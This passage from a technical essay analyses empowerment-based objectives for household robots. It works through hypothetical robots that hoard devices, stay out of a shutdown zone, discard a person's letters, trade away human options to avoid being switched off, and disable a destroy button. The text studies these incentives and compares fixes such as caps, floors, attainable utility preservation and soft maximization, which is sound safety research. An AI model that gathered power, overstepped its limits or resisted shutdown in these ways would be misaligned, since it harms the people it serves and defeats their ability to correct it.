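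The unmodified measure left out both the wound and the death that the wound brought closer. Guckelsberger and colleagues could have made the companion look further ahead, but they feared that this would be expensive to compute and might make the companion overcautious. Their change to the model of a wounded character, which they call health-performance consistency, uses the ratio

γ = current health / maximum health.

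Each action has its normal result with probability γ. Otherwise it fails, and the character ends up in a default state, such as the one that standing idle would produce. The justification is that living things become less able to act as their health declines, whereas in many games declining health doesn't affect what a character can do until it reaches zero.

A simplified example shows how this restores a gradient. Suppose the player has four moves, each of which works with probability γ and otherwise leaves them where they are, and cannot choose to stand still. Their one-step empowerment is γ · log2 4, or 2γ bits. With ten health points out of ten they have 2 bits, with nine they have 1.8, and with one they have 0.2. Each lost health point immediately reduces empowerment by 0.2 bits, long before death comes within the horizon. In the actual game, the modified companion could clearly distinguish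 the positions from which its shots would help the player.

Guckelsberger and colleagues regard the modification as a heuristic that a companion with a long enough lookahead would not need. It worked because the designers knew which slow harm mattered and the game already represented it as a single number. A household robot could slowly harm someone by letting their skills decline, wasting their savings or driving away their friends. The designer would need to link the current state of those skills, savings and friendships to what the person can do in the next few steps. E_H would still be flat for any harm that nobody thought of.

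Salge and Polani describe the same limit. A robot that maximizes human empowerment might stop a bullet or keep someone from falling into a pit, but it would need a massively longer horizon to accept a restriction now for a much later benefit. They compare this to environmental policy, which restricts people in the short term to prevent long-term damage that a robot with a short horizon would not take into account when weighing the restriction.

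### Do longer horizons remove flat regions?

On the open grid, a longer horizon lets the robot affect E_H from more cells but reduces its effect from each one. With ten steps instead of three, the person can reach 221 cells, and the robot affects E_H from 220 cells instead of 24. But a robot right next to the person now lowers E_H by only 0.02 bits, down from 0.18. From most cells, the robot blocks only the cell it occupies, which lowers E_H by less than 0.007 bits. With a tolerance of 0.01 bits, all but 36 of the 220 positions count as tied with standing far away.

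Walls also affect the result. Suppose the person stands in the middle of a room of five by five cells. A doorway one cell wide, in the centre of one wall, leads to a second room of the same size. The robot could stand on any of 50 cells.

| | 2-step horizon | 12-step horizon |
|---|---|---|
| E_H when the robot is out of the way | 3.70 bits | 5.64 bits |
| Loss when it stands next to the person | 0.24 or more bits | none |
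| Loss when it stands in the doorway | none | 1 bit |
| Robot positions that cost the person nothing | 38 | 47 |

The longer horizon captures the most serious obstruction, since a robot in the doorway cuts off half the building. But a robot standing directly in front of the person no longer reduces the person's empowerment, because in twelve steps the person can walk around it and still reach everything else. The flat region has moved and grown from 38 positions to 47.

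Ji and colleagues find a related shift for a single agent. When they add narrow openings to a grid, empowerment peaks at the openings instead of the centre, provided that the effective horizon is long enough.

If the horizon is long enough for an agent to reach every state from every other, empowerment is the same everywhere. Salge and colleagues give the example of a ten-by-ten maze where 100-step empowerment is log2 100, or 6.64 bits, in every cell. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". Agents that know and can do everything find no structure in the world, so they need avatars with limited powers to interact with it meaningfully.

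*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) proposes discounted empowerment as a remedy for single agents. This measure adds up the empowerment values for several horizons and gives the longer ones less weight. In the two rooms, the sum would fall both when the robot crowds the person and when it blocks the doorway. It would also vary slightly across most of the building, because a robot further from the person gets in the way at fewer horizons. A strict lexical ordering would send the robot to the spot where it is least in the way, however small the difference, while a tolerance would make many of these spots tie again. Harm that comes after the longest horizon still has no effect on the sum.

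The choice of horizon is also somewhat arbitrary, as *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) points out. It also argues that empowerment can miss how much control an agent has over what happens before the horizon ends. In the two rooms, a robot could hold the person still for the first eight steps of a 20-step horizon without lowering E_H, because the person could still use the remaining twelve steps to reach any cell that the robot leaves free.

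In a noisy world, a longer horizon can instead push empowerment towards zero. The usual calculation is open-loop, meaning it assumes the agent picks a whole sequence of actions in advance and can't react to what happens. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) tests this in a grid with a dangerous area, where the valid moves depend on where the agent stands in a checkerboard pattern. Because of noise, an agent that follows a fixed sequence soon loses track of its position and falls into a trap. Its empowerment in this area is low and falls further as the sequences grow from one step to six.

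Salge and colleagues expected that allowing for reactions would make little difference in most scenarios, but here it clearly matters. A robot that computes E_H without allowing for reactions would underestimate people's empowerment in unpredictable surroundings, because people react to what they see. With a long horizon, its estimate might be close to zero whatever the robot did.

### Do richer sensors help?

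Some regions are flat because the person in the designer's model senses too little, as with the box that an agent could push but not sense. Salge, Glackin and Polani note in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) that a designer may also restrict the sensors deliberately to focus empowerment on particular aspects of the world.

Adding a sensor helps only if the person's actions affect what it detects. Letting the person see a distant robot adds nothing to E_H if the robot ignores them. If the person can signal the robot to switch on a lamp, and can see the lamp, E_H depends on the robot's position even when the robot is far away, because the robot has to stay where it can see the signal.

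Sensors can also be too rich. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that senses every action it has taken, so every sequence of actions counts as a different outcome and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sequences. For the person on the grid, three steps with five actions give 125 sequences, or 6.97 bits. This figure would be the same whether the person was in the open, blocked by a robot, or locked in a cupboard, because trying to walk north into a wall would count as a different outcome from trying to walk south into one. A designer who gave the modelled person a perfect memory of their own actions, perhaps for realism, would make E_H useless for protecting them.

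### Concave transforms

A designer could also apply a concave function to human empowerment, so that each further bit counts for less than the one before. This can't remove a flat region, because equal values of E_H stay equal. If the function always increases, it also keeps the options in the same order, so it doesn't change a strict lexical choice between outcomes that are certain. But it does change how much a loss counts in a weighted sum, and which options fall within a tolerance.

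Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive an objective with this shape. It measures power by the goals people could attain, but the scale is similar: a person who can be sure of attaining any one of k goals has log2 k bits. For one setting of its parameters, the objective satisfies the recursion

−2^(−L(s)) = −2^(−ηP(s)) + γ · E[−2^(−L(s′))].

P(s) is the combined power of all the people in the present state s, L(s) is their long-term power, and s′ is the next state. η is a positive number, and γ discounts the future. The first term on the right is the present period's contribution, which equals −1/k when there is a single person and the remaining parameters are set to 1.

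For a person with 1 bit, a second bit raises this term from −1/2 to −1/4, a gain of 0.25. For a person with 10 bits, an eleventh adds about 0.0005, or 1/512 as much. No increase in that person's power could add more than 0.001, because the term can never rise above zero. Gains to people who are already powerful therefore add almost nothing, though always more than zero.

Heitzig and Potham intend this, because their main concern is disempowerment. They require that adding an all-powerful person leave P unchanged. They also show that, with a suitable parameter, taking away one person's last bit outweighs any gain to seven others who have one bit each.

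Their objective has no term for the robot's own empowerment. Suppose a designer added one to each period's contribution, with a weight of 0.01 per robot bit. A person with 1 bit would be well protected, because losing it lowers the objective by 0.5, and the robot would have to gain more than 50 bits to offset that. But reducing a person from 10 bits to 7 lowers the objective by only 1/128 − 1/1024, or about 0.007, so the robot would do it to gain a single bit. The most powerful person is therefore the least protected, whereas an ordinary weighted sum gives the least protection to the person with the fewest options. A tolerance of 0.01 on this scale would go further and make any two options tie if both leave the person with at least 100 attainable goals.

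The result is different if the designer adds the self-term to L instead. L is a logarithm, which undoes the exponential. For one person whose power stays constant, L is that power in bits plus a constant, so adding 0.01 · E_R gives a weighted sum. The robot would then take 3 bits from the person only if it gained more than 300 bits itself.

The near-flatness returns with more people. If one person has 1 bit and another has 10, their combined power P is −log2(1/2 + 1/1024), or 0.997 bits. Reducing the second person from 10 bits to 7 lowers P only to 0.978. If these levels stay constant, L falls by the same 0.02 bits, and a robot with a weight of 0.01 would accept that loss to gain 2 bits of its own.

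## What the robot does when its own empowerment decides

Experiments on agents that maximize only their own empowerment are a good guide to how a robot with a self-term will choose between options that tie on human empowerment, E_H.

### Gathering, building and keeping away

In games, empowerment tends to rise with ordinary success. Guckelsberger and colleagues give the examples of stockpiling resources in a strategy game, collecting items in a role-playing game and picking up stronger weapons in a shooter, all of which give a character more options. A robot that collects keys and tools in the shared building gains empowerment in the same way.

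An agent can also increase its empowerment by changing its surroundings. The agents in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* live in a small world of blocks inspired by Minecraft, where they can pick up, place or destroy one block at a time. Before each turn, an agent simulates 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions from each state it could move to. It then picks the action after which it could reach the most locations. Salge, Glackin and Polani gave this rule to agents with three different bodies, each starting on top of five layers of earth.

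The climbing agent, which could step up one block at a time, dug down and used the blocks to build staircases. The flying agent dug out the middle of the world and destroyed the blocks, which were only obstacles to it. The third agent could neither climb nor fly, and it usually left everything alone because it couldn't get out of a hole.

Salge and his colleagues then calculated how much empowerment each of these worlds would give an agent with a different body. The climber and the flyer had each made a world that suited its own body better than the other's. The climber sometimes created an arrangement that was also good for a flyer, but only by accident. A robot that rearranges a house to increase its own empowerment will likewise adapt the house to its own body, which may have wheels or a three-metre reach.

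Salge and his colleagues also suggest trying empowerment on a robot that can reshape its own tools with hot-melt adhesive, to see whether it would modify itself to have more influence on the world.

The block-moving agents also protected themselves. In one world, lava spread from a corner and killed any agent next to it. The agents had no separate penalty for dying, but none died in about 50 trials. Most built a small island, while others dug caves or stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. They all started from the same position, and their methods differed only because of random sampling, so a designer may know that a robot will protect itself without knowing how.

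Narrow places reduce empowerment too. In two steps, an agent can reach any of 13 cells on an open grid, which gives it 3.70 bits of empowerment, but only 5 cells in a corridor one cell wide, which gives it 2.32 bits. Guckelsberger and colleagues' companion would avoid its corridor for this reason if only its own empowerment counted. If following the person down a corridor makes no difference to E_H within the horizon, a robot with a self-term will stay behind.

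The robot will also avoid people who might switch it off. In the shutdown-zone simulation in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani compared two models of how the person would move over the next three steps. With the more accurate model, the boundary between high and low robot empowerment became sharper, and the robot could keep more empowerment near the person by staying where the person was unlikely to go. They add that a robot driven only by its own empowerment has no particular reason to interact with people and is likely to drift away over time. A robot that expects people to repair or recharge it would be an exception.

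A shutdown zone is meant to let a person stop the robot by walking up to it. But if the designer models the person as sensing only their own position, stopping the robot adds nothing to E_H unless the robot is in the way. A robot using a lexical ordering would then keep out of range, and E_H would not reflect any loss.

An unpredictable person reduces the robot's empowerment even if they can't switch it off, because they add noise to the results of its actions. The robot can reduce this noise by learning more about the person, which gives it a reason to watch them closely. It could also make the person more predictable by encouraging them to follow a fixed routine. E_R would then rise and E_H would stay the same, because E_H measures what the person could do, and a habit doesn't change that. The person's life might still become much narrower.

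### How this differs from instrumental power-seeking

AI safety researchers have long argued that capable agents would tend to seek power because it helps with almost any goal. They call a goal that helps with many others a convergent instrumental goal. The best-known theorem on the subject, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* by Alexander Turner and colleagues, shows that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping more options open is optimal for most reward functions an agent might have.

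Critics doubt how much such theorems establish. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that they rely on specific assumptions about the agent's goals and surroundings. Turner and colleagues, for example, assume that the agent maximizes a discounted sum of rewards as it moves through a finite set of states. Tarsney also discusses two more sceptical philosophers. David Thorstad argues that the theorems do not show what they are supposed to, and in particular do not strongly support worries about catastrophe. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not think power is one of them. He adds that if power is defined as something useful, the claim that it is a convergent goal becomes uninteresting.

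This dispute is about agents whose goals are unknown. A robot whose objective includes its own empowerment has an explicit goal of gathering options, so the critics' doubts are no reason to expect it to gather fewer of them.

Tarsney's results show how large the difference is. He considers an agent that maximizes expected utility and whose goals are random, in the sense that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it wants. He proves that if one situation offers this agent everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. The agent isn't certain to, because it may have no use for the extra possibilities. A robot with random goals will therefore probably collect the tools if they leave it able to do everything it could do by waiting. A robot with a self-term will always collect them when the two options tie on E_H.

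Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and power may not predict how an agent with random goals will make such choices. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict them in every case. His proof compares two kinds of influence. With four possible outcomes, for example, an agent in one situation can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other situation, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

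An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first situation, where it can avoid that outcome completely. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where it gets that outcome half the time instead of a third of the time. Without knowing which kind of goal is more common, we can't say which situation an agent with random goals will probably choose. But empowerment is a single number, so it always allows the two situations to be compared without that knowledge. A robot maximizing its own empowerment always chooses the first, where its empowerment is log2 4 − log2 3, or 0.42 bits, over the second, where it is 0.21 bits.

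An agent that wants power for some further purpose has a reason to use it, just as someone saving for a house eventually spends the money on one. But a robot that values the options themselves has no reason to use them up. The block-moving agent that couldn't climb is a small example. Its empowerment included all the places it could reach by digging, and it kept that empowerment high by never digging.

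Tarsney expects convergence to be most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. In a world with many rivals, seeking power is risky and may require an agent to give up other things it wants, such as a quiet private life. The self-term gives no value to a quiet life, so when options tie on human empowerment, only the risk of losing some of its own options restrains the robot.

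### Accumulation over time

Suppose the robot in the shared building has collected the keys and tools, which give it 6 bits of empowerment. In each later round, it can gather one more device that it can switch on or off, which adds 1 bit without reducing the person's empowerment. After 20 rounds, the robot can bring about roughly a million times as many outcomes as at the start, while the person still has 3 bits.

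Under a weighted sum, gathering more things does not by itself make the robot more willing to take the lift, which lowers the person's empowerment by 1 bit. Suppose first that the lift multiplies the robot's outcomes by four, whatever else the robot has. Because empowerment is a logarithm, the lift then adds 2 bits to the robot's empowerment after 20 rounds, just as it does at the start. With a weight ratio of λ = 0.4, those 2 bits count as 0.8, which is less than the person's loss of 1, so the robot still never takes the lift.

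The result changes if the robot's possessions work better together. Suppose each round instead brings a key that opens two cupboards, one on the ground floor and one upstairs, each with a switch inside. The robot can get upstairs only by lift, so each key is worth 1 bit without the lift and 2 bits with it. After one round, the lift is worth 3 bits, which count as 1.2 human bits, and the robot takes it.

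Like an upgrade, gathering also gives the robot more to lose if it is switched off. The table lists the largest loss of human empowerment that the robot would accept for each purpose at λ = 0.4.

| Free rounds | E_R without the lift | To take the lift, if its value is fixed | To take the lift, if keys work upstairs | To avoid being switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 bits | 0.8 bits | 0.8 bits | 2.4 bits |
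| 1 | 7 bits | 0.8 bits | 1.2 bits | 2.8 bits |
| 2 | 8 bits | 0.8 bits | 1.6 bits | 3.2 bits |
| 6 | 12 bits | 0.8 bits | 3.2 bits | 4.8 bits |

After two rounds in which the person lost nothing and the designer left the weights unchanged, the robot would give up all 3 bits of the person's empowerment to avoid being switched off.

Accumulation can also make a trade less attractive. If the robot gathers equipment for climbing the stairs, the lift adds less to what it can do. The lift also adds less as E_R approaches its ceiling. But a gathered key might open the lift's control room and give the robot a new way to take over the lift. To predict whether free gathering will lead to a harmful trade, a designer would need to know which possessions are complements and which are substitutes.

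Under a lexical ordering, every entry in the last three columns of the table would be zero. But the rule sets no fixed limit on how many devices the robot gathers. A twenty-first device adds as much as the first, and a device that brings new actions also raises the ceiling on E_R. The robot would stop only when another device hindered it more than it helped, or when gathering began to lower E_H.

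The block-moving agents settled down, but the experiments tightly limited how much they could gather. The agents could carry only one block and lived in very small worlds. Their empowerment counted only the locations they could reach, so a pile of blocks added to it only if it helped them move. The flying agent often left blocks in the corners because removing them wasn't worth leaving the middle. These results are weak evidence about how much a robot would gather in a large building where every device counted toward its empowerment.

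### Is gathering harmless if it leaves the human term unchanged?

A defender of the lexical ordering could accept all this and still argue that the gathering does no harm. The self-term decides only between options that tie on E_H, so it never leads the robot to lower E_H. If E_H captures everything the person could lose, the person loses nothing, whether the robot has 6 bits of empowerment or 26.

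For exact ties, the argument is valid and its first step is true by definition, so it depends on the premise that E_H captures everything the person could lose. That premise is doubtful, because the robot protects only the capacities that the designer's model of the person includes.

Suppose the designer's model of the person counts only the rooms they can reach. A storeroom has twenty shelves full of the person's letters and photographs, and the robot needs one shelf for each new device. Throwing away the contents of a shelf doesn't change which rooms the person can reach, so E_H stays at 3 bits while E_R rises by 1 bit. The robot therefore clears all twenty shelves.

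Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied this kind of problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person cares about several attributes of a world with limited resources, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. They find conditions under which optimizing such an objective indefinitely makes the person arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, the agent keeps moving resources from the omitted attributes to the ones it is rewarded for.

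The storeroom is less extreme because there are only twenty shelves to lose, but the robot diverts resources in the same way. If E_H were the robot's whole objective and nothing could raise it further, the robot would have no reason to prefer clearing the shelves to leaving them alone, though it might clear one by chance if it broke ties at random. With the self-term, it clears every shelf it can use.

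Adding the letters to the model of the person would protect only the letters. As it searched for more options, the robot would still find whatever else the model left out, such as quiet, privacy or the ability to stop the robot.

E_H can also fail to reflect a later loss, even if the model includes the right things. Suppose the building has twenty spare batteries, and the person can use at most one within the horizon. The other nineteen make no difference to E_H, so the robot takes them. A month later the power fails, and the person needs ten. Returning the batteries would now raise E_H, so the lexical ordering requires the robot to put this ahead of its own empowerment. The person gets the batteries if the robot still has them, they still work, and it can bring them within the horizon. Even with the correct priorities, the robot can't help in time if it has built the batteries into its own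 body or is at the other end of the building.

Irreversible changes are worse, because no later priority can undo them. The agent that couldn't climb avoided digging because it would have been stuck in the hole. Empowerment can therefore protect an agent from irreversible changes that limit it, but not anyone whose empowerment the measure leaves out. The flying agent destroyed blocks that a climber could have used for stairs. If a flying robot did this in a house before a person moved in, and the person's arrival was beyond the horizon, E_H would not reflect the loss until the blocks were gone.

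Defenders might reply that the robot can have power without reducing the person's. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would accept any toppings anyone suggested. Each friend has complete power over the order without reducing the others' power. He thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

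A robot with a lexical ordering defers to E_H whenever its own empowerment conflicts with it. But E_H measures the person's options, so deferring to it is not the same as deferring to the person. If the person asks for the letters back and the model doesn't include letters, returning them does not raise E_H. It does lower E_R, because the robot needs the shelves, so the robot keeps the letters.

The more the robot has gathered, the more damage it can also do if something goes wrong. Its estimate of E_H might be wrong, or someone might hack it and change its objective. In either case, a robot that controls twenty devices throughout the building can do more harm than one with a set of keys. The harmlessness argument assumes that the priority of human empowerment works perfectly, and the person depends more on that assumption as the robot gathers more.

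### Could the gathered resources later serve the person?

Salge and Polani's argument for readiness may be a better defence of gathering, since a well-equipped robot could help the person in more emergencies. Some of the block-moving experiments support this. A second climber put into the same world could use the first climber's staircase and would immediately have more empowerment. So a robot with a body like a person's may leave behind things that people can use, even though it made them for itself.

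How much the person benefits depends on whether the robot will give up what it has gathered. Suppose the person gains 1 bit if the robot hands over equipment worth 5 bits to the robot. Under a lexical ordering, the robot hands it over. Under a weighted sum with λ = 0.4, the robot keeps it, because its loss counts as 2 human bits and outweighs the person's gain. The defence is therefore much stronger for a lexical ordering, under which the robot will give up anything it has to help the person as soon as the person's need appears within the horizon.

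Under the self-term, the robot also gathers the wrong things, because an object that adds many bits to the robot's empowerment may be of little use to the person. Twenty lamps with separate switches add 20 bits. A first-aid kit might add only 1 bit, although it could save the person's life. If the robot has room for either the lamps or the kit, but not both, it takes the lamps. A human term would rank the kit higher if it had a long enough horizon and the model included injuries.

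## Ways to limit, reverse or remove the self-term

One way to limit the self-term is to cap it, so that the robot's empowerment stops counting once the robot has enough. A designer may want the robot to keep its battery charged but not to fill a room with lamps, and an uncapped self-term rewards the twentieth lamp as much as the first.

### A cap on robot empowerment

With a cap C, the objective uses the smaller of E_R and C. Suppose C is 6 bits and λ is 0.4. Collecting the tools still scores 3 + 0.4 · 6 = 5.4. Taking the lift scores 2 + 0.4 · 6 = 4.4, whether it gives the robot 8 bits or 12, so the more capable robot now leaves the lift alone too. The robot will never give up more than λC bits of human empowerment for its own, however much equipment it acquires.

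Here λC is 2.4 bits, most of what the person has, and a robot at its cap would accept the person losing that much to avoid shutdown. A lexical ordering with a capped self-term rules out such trades. It also seems to end gathering, since a robot with 6 bits gains nothing from a seventh.

That is true only if the robot is certain to keep what it has. Suppose it holds six devices worth 1 bit each, and each has a one-in-ten chance of failing before the next step. Its expected capped empowerment is 5.4 bits. Two spare devices raise this to 5.96 bits and a third to 5.99. Each further spare adds a smaller but still positive amount, and under a strict lexical ordering any gain breaks a tie, so the robot keeps collecting spares. If the designer has it ignore gains in E_R below 0.01 bits, it stops after the third spare.

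A cap also doesn't control which things the robot gathers. If the cap is 6 bits, a robot with six lamps it can switch on or off has already reached it, and gains nothing from fetching a first-aid kit.

### A minimum the robot must keep

The designer could instead require the robot to keep at least m bits of its own empowerment and otherwise maximize only the human term. With m = 2, all three options in the building are permissible. The robot rejects the lift because it lowers E_H. Collecting the tools and waiting are tied, so the designer still needs a tie-break, such as inaction or asking. With m = 4, waiting is no longer permissible and the robot collects the tools.

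With m = 7, the robot takes the lift, because only the lift gives it 7 bits or more. The person loses 1 bit, but the robot would take the lift even if the person lost all 3. The robot must meet the minimum before it maximizes anything, so its own empowerment has absolute priority until it has m bits. A robot that is off has 0 bits, so any minimum above zero forbids the robot from accepting shutdown while it has an alternative. The dungeon companion that died to save a player with one health point could not have done so under this rule.

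Reversing the order removes the danger. The robot would first find the options with the highest E_H and then, among those, prefer one that leaves it with at least m bits. But this is close to a lexical ordering with a cap at m, and an uncertain robot would again collect spares to make sure it keeps at least m bits.

### A floor under human empowerment

Heitzig and Potham mention that a robot could instead optimize some other quantity under the constraint that long-term human power never decreases, or never falls below its initial level. They warn that this constrained problem may have no solution. A fire or an illness can reduce what a person can do no matter how the robot acts, and the designer then needs a further rule for choosing among options that all break the constraint.

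In the building, a floor of 3 bits on the person's empowerment rules out the lift. If the robot maximizes its own empowerment within that limit, it collects the tools, as it would under a lexical ordering. The two designs differ when the robot could increase the person's empowerment. Suppose it can either unlock a room, which raises the person from 3 bits to 4, or gather another device. Under the lexical ordering it must unlock the room, but under the floor it can gather the device, because the person already has the required 3 bits.

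Heitzig and Potham also sketch a more careful constraint. An action is permissible if it leads to expected long-term human power at least as high as if everyone's combined power stayed at its present level forever. Within this limit, the robot would assist the person it works for, whose goals it would have to infer. The rule allows temporary losses of human power if later gains make up for them.

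The constraint would protect the person much less if the robot pursued its own empowerment within the limit. Suppose builders are about to open a new wing, which would raise the person's empowerment from 3 bits to 4. The robot could occupy the whole wing and leave the person at 3 bits without breaking the constraint. If a fire then reduced the person's empowerment to 2 bits, the constraint would require no more than 2 from then on.

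### A penalty on changes in the robot's power

Unlike these designs, attainable utility preservation makes the robot prefer less power to more in some circumstances. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) assumes that designers will often specify a reward function wrongly and correct it later. Correction is useless if the agent has already done something irreversible, so the paper aims for an agent that pursues its current reward while keeping its ability to pursue others.

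The agent receives a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, its attainable utility Q_i(s, a) is the most discounted reward it could go on to collect after taking action a in state s. The designer also picks a baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − μ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, a₀)| / scale

where R is the reward for its task, μ sets the strength of the penalty, and the scale makes the penalty comparable across situations. An action costs more the further it moves the agent's abilities from where doing nothing would have left them, in either direction.

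*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, reports tests in a range of small grid environments. The method worked even with randomly generated auxiliary rewards, which carry no information about what the designer wants. Its variants also compared favourably with a method that preserves the agent's ability to reach different states. These environments are a reasonable first test because they isolate particular incentives, but they provide little evidence about how a robot would behave in a building full of things to collect.

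A similar rule for empowerment would score each option as E_H minus μ times the difference between the robot's empowerment after that option and after waiting. With μ = 0.1, waiting scores 3, gathering the tools scores 3 − 0.4 = 2.6, and the lift scores 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, so the robot waits. It would do the same with any positive μ, because waiting and gathering the tools have the same E_H and, of the two, only gathering is penalized.

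The comparison with a baseline is necessary. If the designer only reversed the sign of the self-term, subtracting 0.1 · E_R, the robot would score 2.8 for waiting and 3 for switching itself off, so it would shut down whenever nobody needed it within the horizon.

The penalty can also discourage useful preparation. If a robot fetches a first-aid kit before any accident is in prospect, it is penalized for the extra power and gains nothing on the human term, so it gives up the readiness that Salge and Polani value. The penalty also applies when the robot gives power away. Suppose that handing over equipment worth 5 bits to the robot would give the person 1 bit. At μ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.5 and the robot hands it over. At μ = 0.4 the penalty is 2 and the robot keeps it, as it would with a positive self-term of the same weight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) justifies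 penalizing change in both directions as a way to help avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve specific capabilities. Penalizing only increases in power seems better for a robot that ought to hand things over when people need them.

Heitzig and Potham object that attainable utility preservation measures what an action rules out from the agent's perspective, not what people can do. Its designers hope that an agent which stays able to pursue arbitrary objectives will usually stay able to pursue the right one. There is less reason for that hope when the agent's body differs from a person's. For example, a robot on wheels can block a staircase with boxes without changing what it can do itself. Blocking the stairs would lower the human term, but only if the designer's model of the person includes the upper floor.

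The robot could also get around the penalty by building a second machine to fetch and carry things for the person. If the robot couldn't command that machine afterwards, its own empowerment would hardly change, so the penalty wouldn't cover whatever power the machine later acquired.

The strength of the penalty is as hard to choose as λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proposes to adjust it during operation with conformal methods, statistical procedures that can tighten or loosen a threshold as errors come in. This gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It improves on a fixed strength, but it works best for harms that someone notices soon after they happen. If a robot gathered devices for a year before the person missed any of them, the method would have no errors to learn from until then.

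### Soft maximization

Another approach leaves the objective alone and makes the robot optimize it less hard. Under soft maximization, the robot chooses at random but favours options with higher scores. The odds between two options are

2^(β · difference in score)

where β sets how hard the robot optimizes. At β = 0 it picks any option with equal probability, and as β grows it approaches ordinary maximization. Heitzig and Potham use this rule with their measure of long-term human power. They choose a finite β because their measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, and full maximization might drive those to very undesirable states. Too low a β has the opposite risk, since the robot will then take actions that are disempowering even by its own measure.

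In a flat region the human term cancels out, so the scores of two options differ only by λ times the difference in E_R. Suppose λ is 0.1 and one option gives the robot 4 bits more empowerment than the other. Their scores then differ by 0.4. With β = 5, the odds that the robot chooses the option that gives it more power are 2^2, or 4 to 1. With β = 50, they are 2^20, or about a million to 1. Without a self-term, the scores are equal and the odds are even at any β.

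The same figures apply to waiting and collecting the tools in the building. The table adds the lift.

| Option | Score at λ = 0.1 | Chosen at β = 5 | Chosen at β = 50 | Chosen at β = 5, no self-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3.2 | 19% | about 1 in a million | 49% |
| Collect keys and tools | 3.6 | 76% | nearly always | 49% |
| Take over the shared lift | 2.8 | 5% | about 1 in a trillion | 1.5% |

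Softness weakens the human term as well as the self-term. At β = 5 the robot takes the lift in one out of twenty decisions, although a robot that maximized the same objective would never take it.

A small preference also adds up over time. Suppose that in each round of a flat region the robot either picks up a device worth 1 bit or puts one back. The two options differ by 2 robot bits, or 0.2 in score, so at β = 5 it picks one up twice as often as it puts one back. On average it gains one device every three rounds, or about twenty in sixty rounds. Without a self-term, its collection would be equally likely to grow or shrink in each round.

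A robot that searches widely has a further problem, because soft maximization gives some probability to every option it finds. With no self-term and β = 5, a robot is 32 times as likely to wait as to take the lift. But if it finds a thousand ways to take the lift, all equally bad for the person, it will take the lift in some form about 94 percent of the time. Raising β to 20 makes this rare again, but if the robot has a self-term, the same change raises the odds of it choosing the tools over waiting from 4:1 to 256:1. So no single β both keeps a wide search safe for the person and keeps the self-term weak.

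### Would the robot look after itself anyway?

The remaining option is to delete the self-term. Because that term gave the robot a reason to survive, a designer who removes it has to consider what else would provide one.

Salge and Polani conjecture that, given a long enough horizon, the human term would lead the robot to maintain itself. Suppose the robot's battery is nearly empty and the person will need it to open a heavy door in three hours. With a ten-minute horizon, the person's empowerment is the same whether the robot recharges or lets its battery run down. With a three-hour horizon, the person's empowerment is 3 bits if the robot is charged and 2 bits if it is not, so the robot recharges without any self-term.

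Salge and Polani did not test the conjecture, and their open-loop calculation of empowerment makes it hard to test. They acknowledge that the calculation cannot formally account for one agent responding to another within the horizon. Much of a robot's value to a person comes from such responses, so the calculation could badly underestimate what the person would lose if the robot broke down.

If the conjecture is right, the robot's reasons to stay functional would also be reasons to resist shutdown, and it would have reason to gather any equipment that might one day help the person. It would then seek power as a means of helping the person, as AI safety researchers expect of agents with many other goals.

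### Heitzig and Potham's robot and its two buttons

Heitzig and Potham proposed the most developed design without a self-term in 2025, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and revised it in 2026. Their robot softly maximizes people's long-term power and forms no beliefs about their actual goals.

In a test of the 2025 version, a locked door stood between a simulated person and their goal in a small grid world. In all five training runs, with β rising to 5, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. Nobody had programmed these steps. The test shows that the human term alone can produce useful behaviour when the robot has something to do for the person, but there was nothing for the robot to gather once the door was open.

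Their analysis of a robot with a pause button and a destroy button is more informative about self-preservation. The robot decides which buttons work. The person has y bits of power while the robot is active and a smaller number, x, while it is paused or destroyed. Each working button gives the person 1 more bit, because the person's possible goals include pausing or destroying the robot. At every step, the person pauses the robot with probability p and destroys it with probability q, if the corresponding button works.

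A working pause button therefore benefits the person at every step, and they lose the robot's help only while it is paused, whereas using the destroy button once ends that help permanently. Heitzig and Potham conclude that for most values of these numbers the robot disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless the person is too likely to use the buttons or the robot's help is too valuable.

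How much is too much? When x and y are large, their approximation says that a working pause button is better than no working button if p · γ · (y − x) is less than 1, where γ is the discount factor. The algebra behind it does not quite match their objective, however. It raises the number of bits to a negative power, whereas the objective uses 2 to the power of minus the number of bits, which makes large losses count for far more. With the objective as they define it, and its two inequality parameters set to 1, the condition becomes

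p · γ · (2^(y − x) − 1) < 1.

The table compares the two for γ = 0.99.

| Value of the robot's help, y − x | Pause button works if p is below (published approximation) | Pause button works if p is below (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | any value | any value |
| 3 bits | 34% | 14% |
| 10 bits | 10% | 0.1% |

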